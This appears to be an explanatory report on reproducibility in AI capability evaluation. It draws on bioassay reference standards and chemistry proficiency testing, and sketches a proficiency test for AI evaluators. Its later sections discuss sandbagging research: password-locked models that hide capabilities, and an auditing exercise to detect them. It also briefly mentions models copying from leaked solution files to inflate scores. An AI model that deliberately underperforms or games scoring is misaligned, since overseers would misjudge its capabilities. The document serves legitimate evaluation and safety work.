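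Developers can also easily train models towards a fixed public test. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI institute warns that overly rigid standards can encourage gaming, and proposes keeping part of each test set private. If a model does much better on the public part than on an equally hard private part, it was probably trained on the public questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on unseen data, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

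The network's guide leaves most questions about agents to other documents. Its practices apply to many agent tests, but it doesn't explain in detail how to design scaffolds, which can change scores far more than wording does.

### How biologists use a shared standard

Test results for biological medicines have long varied between laboratories. The tests often measure a hormone or growth factor by its effect on living cells, and one laboratory's cells may be three times as sensitive as another's. Each laboratory therefore tests the new batch alongside a shared standard, on the same cells, and reports the batch's strength relative to the standard. The World Health Organization supplies such standards for many biological medicines.

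In this invented example, two laboratories measure the dose that produces half of the maximum cell growth.

| Laboratory | Standard (ng/mL) | New batch (ng/mL) | Relative potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 0.80 |

The doses differ threefold between the laboratories, but both find that the new batch is 80% as potent as the standard. The difference in sensitivity cancels out because it affects the new batch and the standard equally.

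The method assumes that the new batch acts like a diluted or concentrated version of the standard. If ρ is the relative potency, a dose d of the new batch must have the same effect as a dose ρd of the standard, whatever the value of d:

effect of new batch at d = effect of standard at ρ × d

Since log(ρd) = log d + log ρ, the two dose–response curves have the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of the dose, but one is shifted sideways by a fixed distance. Biologists therefore call them parallel.

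Now suppose that part of the new batch is damaged and stimulates the cells only weakly. The laboratory might need 1.25 times the standard's dose to get a quarter of the maximum growth, but three times the dose to get three quarters of it. The relative potency would be 0.80 at the first level and 0.33 at the second, so no single figure would describe the batch. Laboratories therefore test several doses and check that the dose-response curves of the batch and the standard are parallel before they report a potency.

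### The same method with AI models

For an AI model, evaluators can treat the token budget as the dose and the success rate as the response. Suppose two evaluators test the same new model and the same reference model, but the second evaluator's worse scaffold lowers every score by 12 points.

| Token budget | Evaluator 1, reference | Evaluator 1, new model | Evaluator 2, reference | Evaluator 2, new model |
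|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 40% | 18% | 28% |
| 2 million | 35% | 45% | 23% | 33% |
| 4 million | 40% | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| 8 million | 45% | 55% | 33% | 43% |

At 4 million tokens, the evaluators report 50% and 38% for the new model, but both find it 10 points ahead of the reference model at every budget. Both also find that the new model needs a quarter of the tokens to reach the same score. The reference model's score with 4 million tokens, which is 40% for evaluator 1 and 28% for evaluator 2, is the new model's score with 1 million.

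The curves may not be parallel in real tests. The AI Security Institute found that, on computer intrusion tasks, newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did. Suppose evaluator 1's new model gained 8 points from each doubling of the token budget instead of 5. It would need about a third of the reference model's tokens to reach 35%, but only about a fifth to reach 45%. The evaluator would have to publish both curves, because no single ratio would describe the difference.

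The method also fails when changing the scaffold helps one model more than the other. This happened in the results that Batzner and colleagues collected for CORE-Bench Hard, the test of reproducing published research. Suppose two evaluators use Anthropic's Opus 4.1 as the reference for its successor, Opus 4.5, and each chooses one of these scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Opus 4.1 (reference) | Opus 4.5 | Difference (points) |
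|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

The first evaluator would report that the new model solves 1.8 times as many tasks as the reference model, and the second would report that it solves 17% fewer. Comparing against the reference model widens the gap between the evaluators from 35.6 points in their raw scores for Opus 4.5 to 44.5 points in their relative results.

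Taken alone, the second evaluator's result could be due to chance. The percentages are all multiples of 1/45, which implies 45 tasks, so a gap of 8.9 points is only four tasks. But the lead changes by 20 tasks between the scaffolds, about three times the standard error if the four runs are independent. Hardy and colleagues found that model rankings were more consistent across scaffolds on this benchmark than on any of the eight others they analysed, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to unusually erratic tests.

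### What a reference model can still do

Testing a reference model can reveal a fault even when it can't correct for one. If Singapore had also tested a reference model known to score 96% in the GSM8K pilot, and had measured only 90%, it would have had reason to look for a fault before seeing anyone else's results. Adding six points to every model's score would not have properly corrected the results, because part of the problem was a token limit, which lowers scores more for models that reason at length.

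Evaluators can use a second reference model to check whether a correction is safe. Suppose earlier tests have put reference models A and B 12 points apart. If a new evaluator also finds a gap of about 12 points, the set-up probably affects A and B equally. If the gap is 3 points, the set-up favours one of them and might also favour or penalise the new model. The references should come from different developers, since two models from one developer may work better with the same tools. Even if the gap matches, the result is evidence only about A and B.

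A downloadable model makes a better reference than one available only online, because its developer can't change or withdraw copies that people already have. Every evaluator can use an identical copy, and the supply won't run out as a chemical reference material eventually does. Evaluators should run the model themselves with the same software, since its scores can differ depending on which company hosts it.

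Over time, a reference model also becomes too weak for new tests. If it fails every task, evaluators learn nothing about their set-up from its results. They would then need to replace it, and to test the old and new references side by side for a while so that later results could be compared with earlier ones.

### What a reader needs to repeat a test

A reader who wants to repeat a test, or to find out why a second test came out differently, needs to know what the evaluator did. The Canadian institute and the network between them ask for most of the following:

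- the question the evaluation is meant to answer, and the kind of user it represents
- the exact version of the model, the company or software that ran it, and whether its safeguards were on
- the version of the benchmark, the items used, and any items left out
- the full prompt, including any system message and worked examples, with the temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and output limit
- the scaffold and its version, the tools, the token budget and the number of attempts
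- the scoring code, the version and prompt of any judge model, how far people checked its verdicts, and how the evaluator combined several attempts into one score
- the elicitation methods the evaluator tried and rejected, and the tasks used to tune them
- the uncertainty of the result
- the evaluator's relationship with the developer

Full reporting requires a long list of details, but it is practical. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, includes its prompt templates, its rule for extracting answers to multiple-choice questions, and the prompts for its grading models.

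ISED illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better. Like the uncertainties the institutes stated in the GSM8K pilot, this interval doesn't account for how the score might change with a different evaluator.

### How much evaluators actually report

Batzner and colleagues run a project, also called *Every Eval Ever*, that provides a shared format and public database for AI test results. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, which had arrived in 31 formats. With each format weighted equally, the temperature and output limit were present in 23% of records on average, and the company that served the model in 27%. With each result weighted equally, the serving company was missing or unknown in 98% of records.

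In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to about 102,000 results. For ordinary benchmarks they looked for only two settings, the temperature and the output limit. For agents they also looked for details such as the scaffold and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these. None of the agent results included the limits on the run.

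For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both developers and outside evaluators, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

These two studies are not independent, because *Evaluation Cards* takes its results from the *Every Eval Ever* database. The database may lack some settings that evaluators published elsewhere, such as in an appendix. But the *Frontier Lag* audit, which examined academic papers directly, also found that very few of them reported every relevant setting, so the database is unlikely to be the main cause of the gaps.

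Readers can seldom make up for missing settings by comparing two evaluators' results, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Of the pairs with results from several parties, 7.2% differed by more than the 5% threshold set by Reuel and colleagues. Among the 181 groups of results in which different organisations had reported on the same metric, the share was 51.9%. The researchers note that their threshold ignores chance, and on a test with 30 questions a difference of two answers is enough to exceed it. The 51.9% is therefore evidence that published scores often don't match, but it doesn't measure how often differences in method caused the mismatch.

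### What happened when researchers reran published results

Batzner and colleagues also reran some published tests from HELM, an evaluation package from Stanford University, which they chose because its records include the model's answer to each question. They tested three downloadable models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the new scores with the official ones question by question. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, the results mostly agreed, and the researchers traced the main mismatches to faults in procedure.

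Results on one benchmark could not be compared. The task is to decide whether two shop listings describe the same product, and the software picks 1,000 pairs of listings at random from a table. A fixed starting number for the random choice is supposed to give everyone the same pairs. But a later version of a common data library ordered the rows differently, so the same starting number produced 1,000 pairs, none of which were in the original set. The items kept the same ID numbers, so anyone who matched results by number would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

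One model scored zero on a reasoning test because its official answers were blank. Its output had begun with a line break each time, which the software treated as the end of the answer. In the rerun, which used different software, the model's answers earned some points. The researchers could see the blank answers in the shared records, but needed HELM's more detailed files to find out why they were blank.

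A third mismatch, on a test of factual knowledge, needed no repair. The old and new scores agreed on about 92% of items for all three models, but the test runs at a temperature of 1.0, so answers vary by chance. For example, if a model has a 4% chance of success on every item, two runs will both succeed on 0.04² of the items and both fail on 0.96², so they will agree on about 92% even if nothing has gone wrong.

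The researchers could explain these cases because HELM had kept the individual answers. With only the average scores, they could not have told whether a difference came from chance, blank answers or a different set of questions. They could not fully explain some smaller differences, mostly in the oldest of the three models, because too little information about the original set-up had survived.

Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations in the database would cost about $220,000 with a mid-priced model and $370,000 with an expensive one. These estimates exclude agents, repeated runs and models that reason at length. Good records would let evaluators reuse many of the existing results instead.

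### What evaluators should withhold

Full publication can be dangerous when the test concerns weapons, or when the report describes how the evaluator bypassed a model's safeguards. ISED suggests different reports for different readers. The public would get a description of how the evaluator built and checked the test, perhaps with harmless sample questions. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, could see more, and the developer would get the details it needs to fix the model. Someone who reads only the public report could then judge the method but not repeat the test.

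UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agreed that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, and that report templates help. They had not agreed on how flexible the templates should be, since a form designed for multiple-choice questions may have no place to record an agent's tools.

### What the European code requires

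Some developers have made formal commitments on these points by signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission published the final version in July 2025, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to that chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible. They must also have internal validity, so that the result doesn't come from a fault in the test, and external validity, so that it carries over to real conditions. Signatories must keep the risk of under-elicitation low and match their elicitation to the likely misusers and the expected use of the model.

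The code is voluntary. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that don't sign have to show this in another way. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act as adopted in 2024 allows the Commission to fine providers of these models from August 2026. Signatories send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish them in full, so an outside evaluator may still lack the settings needed to repeat a test.

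## How proficiency testing checks a laboratory

A laboratory can follow a validated method, report every setting and still make an error that its own checks miss. For example, if it mislabels a reference standard and uses it for both its measurements and its quality checks, the two will agree despite the error. In a proficiency test, an outside organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and scores each one's result against criteria set in advance. Collaborative trials use a similar procedure to judge a method rather than a laboratory. The online database EPTIS lists about 9,000 proficiency testing schemes.

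### A round, step by step

*The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) sets out the usual procedure. The organiser prepares a batch of material like the samples that laboratories test every day, and divides it into portions. To check that the portions are alike, the organiser picks at least ten at random and analyses each one twice. The standard deviation between portions should be no more than 30% of the standard deviation used for scoring. The organiser also checks that the material will keep until the deadline.

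The laboratories then test their portions unsupervised and without knowing the correct value. They normally choose their own method, but it should be the one they use for routine work, without special refinements. They can't correct or withdraw a result after submitting it, because the test covers calculation and reporting as well as chemistry. A laboratory that writes milligrams instead of micrograms fails, since the same mistake would mislead a customer.

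After the deadline, the organiser tells the laboratories the assigned value, which it treats as correct. Each laboratory receives its own score and an anonymous chart of everyone's results.

### The z score

Most schemes in chemistry use the z score:

z = (x − x_pt) / σ_pt

- x is the laboratory's result.
- x_pt is the assigned value.
- σ_pt is the standard deviation for proficiency assessment. Ideally, it is the largest standard uncertainty that would still make a result good enough for its intended use.

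Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a 2024 leaflet from a European network of analytical chemists, gives the conventional bands for z-scores. A score is satisfactory if |z| is 2 or less, questionable if between 2 and 3, and unsatisfactory if 3 or more. If a laboratory's results have no bias and a standard deviation of exactly σ_pt, about 1 score in 20 will fall outside ±2 by chance, and about 3 in 1,000 outside ±3.

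In this invented example, three laboratories measure iodine in fish sauce. The organiser has set x_pt at 2.50 mg per litre and σ_pt at 0.25 mg per litre.

| Laboratory | Result (mg/L) | Calculation | z | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.65 | 0.15 / 0.25 | 0.6 | Satisfactory |
| B | 1.90 | −0.60 / 0.25 | −2.4 | Questionable |
| C | 3.30 | 0.80 / 0.25 | 3.2 | Unsatisfactory |

Laboratory B's score could be bad luck, but a second such score in the next round would be a reason to act. Laboratory C should look for a cause now. It first checks its records for wrong weights or arithmetic, then tests the same sauce again. If the new result is good, the cause was probably a single mistake. If it is still too high, the laboratory tests samples left over from earlier rounds, whose values it now knows. If those results are also wrong, the method is probably at fault, and so are the laboratory's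 own quality checks, which should have caught the problem. If only this sauce gives a high result, something unusual in it may be interfering with the measurement.

### The zeta score

The z score applies one standard of accuracy to every laboratory. The zeta score instead tests whether a laboratory's error is consistent with the uncertainty the laboratory itself has stated:

ζ = (x − x_pt) / √(u(x)² + u(x_pt)²)

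Here u(x) is the laboratory's standard uncertainty and u(x_pt) is that of the assigned value. The bands are the same as for z. If u(x_pt) is 0.03 mg per litre, the three laboratories get the following scores.

| Laboratory | Stated uncertainty (mg/L) | z | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| B | 0.40 | −2.4 | −1.5 |
| C | 0.20 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Laboratory A's result is accurate enough for the purpose, but its claim to be within a few hundredths of a milligram is wrong. Laboratory B describes its precision correctly but is not precise enough for this work. Laboratory C has both problems.

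Thompson and colleagues advise organisers against issuing zeta scores routinely, because a laboratory can get a good score by stating a large uncertainty. The scores also depend on laboratories knowing their uncertainty. *Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests* (Tangni, Huybrechts and colleagues, 2021) describes two rounds of testing for mould toxins in cereal products, each with about 25 laboratories. In the first round, 19.7% of the results had no stated uncertainty. Some zeta scores were extreme, often because the laboratory had claimed an unusually low uncertainty.

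### Where the assigned value comes from

An organiser can know the correct value by adding a weighed amount of a substance to a material that contains none. This works well for liquids. In a solid food, the added substance may be easier to extract than the same substance occurring naturally, so the test may be easier than testing real samples.

Another option is to have a few expert laboratories measure the material very carefully. Their results are independent of those of the participants, but getting them can take about as much effort as certifying a reference material.

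Most organisers use the consensus of the participants, which costs almost nothing. They calculate it with robust statistics, such as the median, which limit the influence of extreme results. If five laboratories report 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 15.0, the mean is 11.0, but the median is 10.1. Thompson and colleagues say that consensus values have usually been very close to reliable reference values.

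The consensus value from participating laboratories can still be badly wrong if many of them make the same error. *Proficiency and Interlaboratory Variability in the Determination of Phthalate and DINCH Biomarkers* (Mol, Elbers and colleagues, 2022) reports such a case from HBM4EU, a European project that measured people's exposure to chemicals. Laboratories tested urine for MEHP, which the body makes from a common plastic softener. For one sample, the participants' consensus was 1.12 nanograms per millilitre, almost double the expert laboratories' value of 0.567.

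The organisers used the expert value and set σ_pt at 25% of it, so a laboratory that reported 1.12 got a z score of 3.9. If they had used the consensus value, that laboratory would have scored zero, and one that reported the experts' 0.567 would have scored about −2, on the edge of the questionable band. Contamination may explain some of the high results. Another likely cause is that some laboratories prepared samples with an impure enzyme, which can turn traces of the softener itself into MEHP.

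Sometimes there is no usable consensus. In Tangni and colleagues' first round, the results for one toxin were so scattered that the organisers issued no scores for it. They suspected that the participants had split into two groups, partly because laboratories without a suitable internal standard tended to report higher values. (An internal standard is a known amount of a similar substance that the analyst adds to each sample to correct for losses and interference.)

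In small schemes, the average is also uncertain because it comes from only a few results. Thompson and colleagues consider this uncertainty undesirably high with fewer than about 15 laboratories. Kuselman and Fajgelj (2010), in the *IUPAC/CITAC Guide*, recommend that schemes with fewer than 30 participants rely on certified reference materials instead.

For a method-defined quantity, such as loss on drying, the organiser must also say in advance which procedure will determine the assigned value. Otherwise a laboratory could get a poor score for correctly measuring a different quantity.

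### How strict to be

The choice of σ_pt can determine which laboratories pass. If the organiser of the fish sauce round had set σ_pt at 0.40 mg per litre instead of 0.25, the three scores would have been 0.4, −1.5 and 2.0, all satisfactory.

Thompson and colleagues recommend basing σ_pt on what the results are for. A buyer of scrap gold needs an error below one part in a thousand, because a small mistake could cost thousands of euros. If an inspector only wants to know whether soil contains more than 200 parts per million of copper, it hardly matters whether a laboratory reports 20 or 22. Cost matters too, since halving the uncertainty quadruples the cost of the analysis, as a rule of thumb.

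Some organisers instead use the standard deviation of the participants' own results. About 95% of laboratories then get an acceptable score however poor their work, because the standard loosens as results get worse. Regulators can also set the limits. In its 2026 trace element tests, the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, used fixed limits based on US regulations for lead and cadmium.

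### The European medicines laboratories

EDQM coordinates a network of almost 70 official medicines laboratories in more than 40 countries (EDQM, 2025). Because these laboratories share testing, it runs a proficiency testing scheme to check that their results are comparable.

According to EDQM's *A European Scheme Open to the General European OMCLs Network*, the scheme follows ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for organisers of proficiency tests. The laboratories work to ISO/IEC 17025, which covers the competence of testing laboratories. Network members take part for free, and other medicines laboratories, such as those of drug companies and hospital pharmacies, can pay to join. In 2023, six studies of physical and chemical methods averaged 95 laboratories each, and five biological studies averaged 21.

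Each study covers one technique. EDQM's *List of Proficiency Testing Scheme (PTS) Studies planned for 2025* includes studies on acidity (pH), liquid chromatography, gas chromatography, capillary electrophoresis and dissolution, which measures how quickly a tablet releases its drug. The biological studies include tests for viruses in blood plasma and for the strength of flu vaccines.

EDQM supplements these scores by organising audits of laboratories' quality systems, such as a 2025 audit of the chemical and biological departments of a Czech official laboratory.

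### Whether laboratories improve

HBM4EU ran four rounds of proficiency testing between June 2018 and December 2019, and 28 laboratories took part in at least one. They measured 17 substances that the body makes from plastic softeners. In the first round, the organisers could not set an assigned value for seven of these substances. They then held a webinar on likely mistakes, offered training and switched from consensus to expert values. By the end of the programme, on average, 90% of the laboratories' scores were satisfactory.

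For one commonly measured substance, 5OH-MEHP, the standard deviation between laboratories fell from about 25% in the first round to 13% in the final round. Agreement on some harder substances improved only temporarily. For OH-MiDP, the spread fell from about 100% to 28% by the third round, then rose to between 61% and 73% in the fourth.

Some of the overall improvement may have other causes, because the samples and the participating laboratories changed between rounds. With an internal standard matched to the substance, 90% of results were satisfactory in the first round and 95% in the fourth. With a less suitable standard, the figures were 70% and 71%. The scheme gave laboratories good evidence for changing their standard, but those that kept a less suitable one apparently gained little from being tested.

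Mol and colleagues also report that the spread for the easier group of substances was 24% among all laboratories but 17% among those with consistently satisfactory scores. Some of that difference comes from the selection itself, since laboratories chosen for being close to the assigned value will also be close to one another. With σ_pt at 25%, a result can be 50% above or below the assigned value and still be satisfactory, so two laboratories could both pass with results that differ threefold.

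*Implementation of a reference standard and proficiency testing programme* (Lourens, Watkins and colleagues, 2010) describes a smaller programme for laboratories that measure malaria drugs in patients' blood. An error in these measurements could make an underdosed patient look like a case of drug resistance. The organisers add weighed amounts of drug to plasma from healthy volunteers, so they know the correct values. They set σ_pt at 15, 20 or 25% of the assigned value, using the larger percentages for drug levels close to the lowest that the laboratory says it can measure. A laboratory with a less sensitive method can therefore get a better score for the same result.

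*Benefits of a Pharmacology Antimalarial Reference Standard and Proficiency Testing Program* (Lourens, Lindegardh and colleagues, 2014) reports results from eight laboratories in six countries that took part in the program between 2010 and 2013. For chloroquine, which seven of the laboratories measured, a trend line fitted to the scores fell from 0.79 to 0.46, an improvement of about 41%. Both values are well within the satisfactory band. There was no comparison group, and the laboratories also received technical advice and free reference standards, so the improvement can't be credited to the testing alone.

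The faults the programme uncovered are stronger evidence of its value. Some laboratories had reported the wrong units or diluted samples incorrectly, and others had confused a drug with its salt. Chloroquine phosphate, for example, is only about 62% chloroquine by weight. A laboratory that treated it as pure chloroquine would make its standard too weak and report patients' levels about 60% too high. Its own control samples would give the expected results if they were made from the same powder, but a sample prepared elsewhere would expose the error.

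### Limits of a satisfactory score

A satisfactory score is evidence about one kind of measurement on one occasion. A laboratory that measures lead accurately may still be poor at measuring pesticides. Thompson and colleagues warn against averaging scores for different substances, because the average can hide consistently poor results for one of them.

A single round also often misses a moderate bias. Suppose a laboratory's results average one σ_pt too high and vary with a standard deviation of σ_pt. It will get a satisfactory score about 84% of the time and an unsatisfactory one about 2% of the time. The bias becomes clear over several rounds. After nine, the laboratory's average score would be about 1, with a standard error of 0.33. Because individual scores vary this much, one round can't show that a laboratory that scored 0.3 is better than one that scored 1.7.

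Even a long run of good scores may not represent everyday work, because laboratories usually know which samples are tests. They can give these to their best analyst or repeat the measurement until they are confident. Many show their scores to customers and accreditation bodies, which gives them a reason to take special care. Thompson and colleagues say that organisers mostly can't detect or prevent this special treatment. Occasionally, an organiser disguises a test sample as an ordinary customer's.

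## A proficiency test for AI evaluators: design, worked example and limits

A company that wants an outside firm to test its AI system has little evidence to help it choose one. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told fathomai, in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". A food company can ask a laboratory for its proficiency test scores, but no organisation appears to offer an equivalent test for people who measure AI capabilities, so someone would have to design one.

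As in chemistry, the organiser of a round would have to settle on a sample, a correct value and a scoring rule before anyone submitted a result.

One possible design has two parts. In a reproduction test, evaluators would follow a complete written procedure and try to match the organiser's fixed-protocol score. In an elicitation test, they would choose their own methods and try to get the model to perform as well as it can within stated limits. An evaluator could do well on one test and poorly on the other. For example, a team might follow instructions exactly but not know what to try when a model underperforms, or it might build good scaffolds but score the results carelessly.

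### An identical model for everyone

Each participant would receive the same open-weight model, one whose files people can copy and run themselves. The organiser would also publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the files that would almost certainly be different if even one character in them changed. Participants could then confirm that they all had the same sample. Unlike a chemist who prepares fish sauce for a round, the organiser would not have to analyse portions of the sample to show that they are alike, or worry that it will deteriorate before the deadline.

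A model that runs on a company's servers would be a less dependable sample, since the company can change it. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had a hosted model rank ten candidate solutions to a problem, then sent the same 100 requests again at least a day later. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the two sets of rankings agreed at 0.78, below the 0.99 they had required in advance. The technical details returned by the service were the same both times, so Zhu and Zhang could not have used them to tell that the answers would differ.

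Repeats on the same day agreed no better, so the delay was not the cause. Three other companies' services were about as inconsistent. Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server with software designed to give the same output regardless of what else the server was doing. Agreement improved, but only while the server was quiet. Running other requests at the same time increased disagreement more than eightfold. A round would therefore need to include both a copy of the model and instructions for running it.

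Their task was unusually sensitive because the candidates were often nearly tied, so one changed token could alter a whole ranking. An average over hundreds of tasks would vary much less. But a participant with a poor result on a hosted model could always blame the service, and the organiser could not check whether that was true.

### Why the average evaluator is a poor guide

Most chemical schemes take the participants' consensus as the correct value. This could work for the reproduction test, where a faulty set-up can push a score up or down, but it would work badly for the elicitation test, where nearly all the errors are in the same direction.

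In a hypothetical test, a model can solve 70% of a set of tasks, and five evaluators report 40, 44, 45, 48 and 65%. The median is 45%. If the organiser used it as the assigned value, with a σ_pt of 8 points, the evaluator who reported 45% would get a z score of 0 despite underestimating the model by 25 points. The evaluator who reported 65% would get a z score of 2.5, which is classed as questionable, despite being the closest to 70%. Robust statistics make this worse because they reduce the influence of outlying results such as the 65%.

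The organiser could instead lock the capability behind a password, as in the experiments described earlier, and measure how well the model performs with the password.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) sets acceptance rules for such models that an organiser could adapt. The model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one set of tasks, and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 samples and reproducible by others. The password also couldn't contain information about how to solve the tasks, because such a hint could raise the score by itself.

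A second option is to have a panel of expert teams test an ordinary model and use their best result as the reference. This is closer to real work because nobody has tampered with the model. But the panel's result is only a lower bound, and if every team overlooks the same scaffold, the reference will be too low. Panels are also expensive, because several strong teams have to do the full job before the round begins.

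| | Planted capability | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| What the organiser knows | How well the model does with the password | The best score that the panel found |
| Main weakness | May be easier or harder to find than a natural capability | May miss part of the capability |
| Main cost | Training and checking the model | Weeks of expert time |

The weaknesses differ enough that a round could reasonably include one model of each kind. Doing well on both would be better evidence of an evaluator's skill than doing well on only one.

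### The reproduction test

Participants would get the model, 200 tasks and a full description of the procedure, including the prompts, settings, scaffold, scoring rule and number of runs. They would not get the organiser's code, because if everyone ran the same program, the round would test little more than whether they could install it.

To set the assigned value, the organiser and two experienced institutes would each write a version of the test from the description. They would then compare logs until they could explain any difference in their scores, and correct the description wherever they had read it differently. Suppose they agree on 62%.

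Before choosing σ_pt, the organiser should run the procedure several times. Zhu and Zhang set their requirements before measuring how steady their model was, and the model could not meet them. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the requests they eventually made would have revealed this. If the average of five runs usually varies by about 0.7 points in the pilot, a σ_pt of 1.5 points would allow for chance variation while still exposing most serious faults.

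An evaluator who reports 61.4% would then get a z score of (61.4 − 62) / 1.5, or −0.4, which is satisfactory. One who reports 56% would get −4.0 and could check the logs for the cause, which might be a server that cuts off long answers or scoring code that rejects correct ones.

In the institutes' 2024 pilot, Singapore first scored 89.9% on GSM8K, while the US score and Singapore's own corrected score were both close to 96.3%. If a proficiency test had used 96.3% as the assigned value and a σ_pt of 1 percentage point, Singapore's first result would have had a z score of −6.4. Singapore would then have known that something was wrong without seeing anyone else's code.

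### The elicitation test

For the elicitation test, the organiser would fix the limits and leave the method open. A round might allow 160 person-hours and two million tokens per task, with fine-tuning permitted. Taylor and colleagues gave their testing team the same 160 hours in one phase of their exercise, counted from when the team received the models. The team could prepare its tools beforehand, which is reasonable because working evaluators also have tools ready before they start.

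Participants would develop their methods on a set of tuning tasks. Near the deadline, the organiser would release 100 new tasks, and each participant would run its chosen method on them once and report the score. The score is the share of the hidden capability that the participant recovered:

R = (S_lab − S_basic) / (S_ref − S_basic)

- S_lab is the participant's score.
- S_basic is the organiser's score with a plain prompt and no special effort.
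- S_ref is the reference score, from the password or the expert panel.

R is 0 for a participant who does no better than the plain prompt and 1 for a participant who matches the reference. In this invented round, S_basic is 20% and S_ref is 70%, so there are 50 points to recover.

| Evaluator | Score | Calculation | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | (65 − 20) / 50 | 0.9 |
| B | 45% | (45 − 20) / 50 | 0.5 |
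| C | 80% | (80 − 20) / 50 | 1.2 |

The pass mark should depend on how people will use the evaluator's results. If developers normally add a ten-point safety margin to a score, they can tolerate an evaluator who falls up to ten points short. Here that means a score of at least 60%, or an R of 0.8. Evaluator A passes and Evaluator B fails. B missed half of the capability there was to find, and a developer who added ten points to B's 45% would still underestimate the model by 15 points.

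Evaluator C's result of 1.2 means that C reported more capability than the organiser thought the model had. C may have found a better method than the panel did, so that the reference was too low. This can happen with a locked model too, because the password removes the lock but doesn't supply a good scaffold. C may also have taught the model something new by fine-tuning it. Or the score may be wrong, perhaps because the model found a file of answers or the scoring code gave undeserved credit.

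The organiser could separate these cases if participants handed in their methods along with their scores. It would run C's prompts and scaffold on its own copy of the model, with its own scoring code, and repeat any fine-tuning using C's training examples. This would also stop participants from substituting a different model, such as the original version of the model the organiser had locked.

If C's 80% holds up, it becomes the best available reference, and R drops to 0.75 for A and 0.42 for B. It would be unfair to fail A by a standard that nobody had when the round began, so the organiser should keep the original pass mark for that round and use 80% the next time it sends out the model. But it should publish the revised figures, because A's customers will want to know that A missed 15 points rather than 5.

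### How precise the score would be

With 100 tasks, the standard error of evaluator A's score is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100), or about 4.8 percentage points. Since 50 points correspond to an R of 1, this is an error of about 0.1 in R. A's true R could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.1, and B's from 0.3 to 0.7. This round is enough to distinguish A from B, but not A from an evaluator with an R of 0.8. An evaluator whose true R is 0.9 would fall below the pass mark of 0.8 by chance about one time in six, so one narrow failure should lead to further checks rather than the loss of a licence. Halving the standard error would take 400 tasks.

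The uncertainty in C's ten-point lead over the reference depends on whether both were measured on the same tasks. If the organiser had measured S_ref on a separate set of 100 tasks, the gap would have a standard error of about 6 points, and chance could explain it. Using the same tasks for both makes the comparison more precise. If C's method solved 14 tasks that the reference method failed, and failed 4 that the reference method solved, the gap would still be ten points, but its standard error would be about 4 points.

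These errors also limit which models the organiser can use. Taylor and colleagues required a gap of at least 10 points, which was enough for an exercise in detecting hidden abilities. In the formula for R, though, an error of 5 points on a gap of 10 becomes an error of 0.5, which would make the score nearly useless. An organiser would want a gap of at least 40 or 50 points.

### A control model with nothing to find

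A participant who knows that a model has a hidden capability has a reason to keep trying until the score is high, and may not check carefully what raised it. The organiser should therefore also send a second model that lacks the capability, without telling participants which model is which.

Suppose the control model scores 20% with a plain prompt and 28% after the organiser's best efforts. An evaluator who reports 30% has done nothing wrong, but a report of 55% almost certainly means there is a fault in the evaluation, because the excess is more than five standard errors. The same fault could inflate the main model's score. For example, both models may copy from a solution file left in the test environment, and scoring code that rewards blank answers will raise both scores. So the organiser should withhold the evaluator's R for the main model until someone has found the cause.

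In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, the testing team did not have this control problem but still misjudged harmless models. A red team prepared five models, two with hidden abilities and three without, and gave some of them distracting habits such as switching languages. Working at first without training the models, the testers wrongly flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two with hidden abilities, so they classified only one of the five correctly. After another 80 person-hours, with training allowed, they classified two correctly.

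Training sometimes raised the harmless models' scores too, so the organiser must fine-tune the control model before deciding what score to expect from it. Otherwise, the organiser would accuse good evaluators of cheating. A weak control model may also miss hard-to-find answers that the stronger main model finds, so the organiser still has to read some of the logs.

### Would a good score predict good work?

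The most serious doubt about planted capabilities is that they may not behave like natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a locked model's internal workings may differ from those of a model whose abilities are naturally hard to elicit. The result also depends on how well the organiser has locked the model. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist prompts designed to trick them, so those models were a poor test of such prompts.

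Taylor and colleagues add that locked models may be easier to elicit than models that hold back without having been deliberately trained to. After their exercise, they found that training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in every locked model. Training on other tasks didn't work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. So if a round allowed fine-tuning and supplied worked answers for the tuning tasks, nearly every participant might get an R close to 1. The planted capability would then test little more than whether participants had thought to fine-tune.

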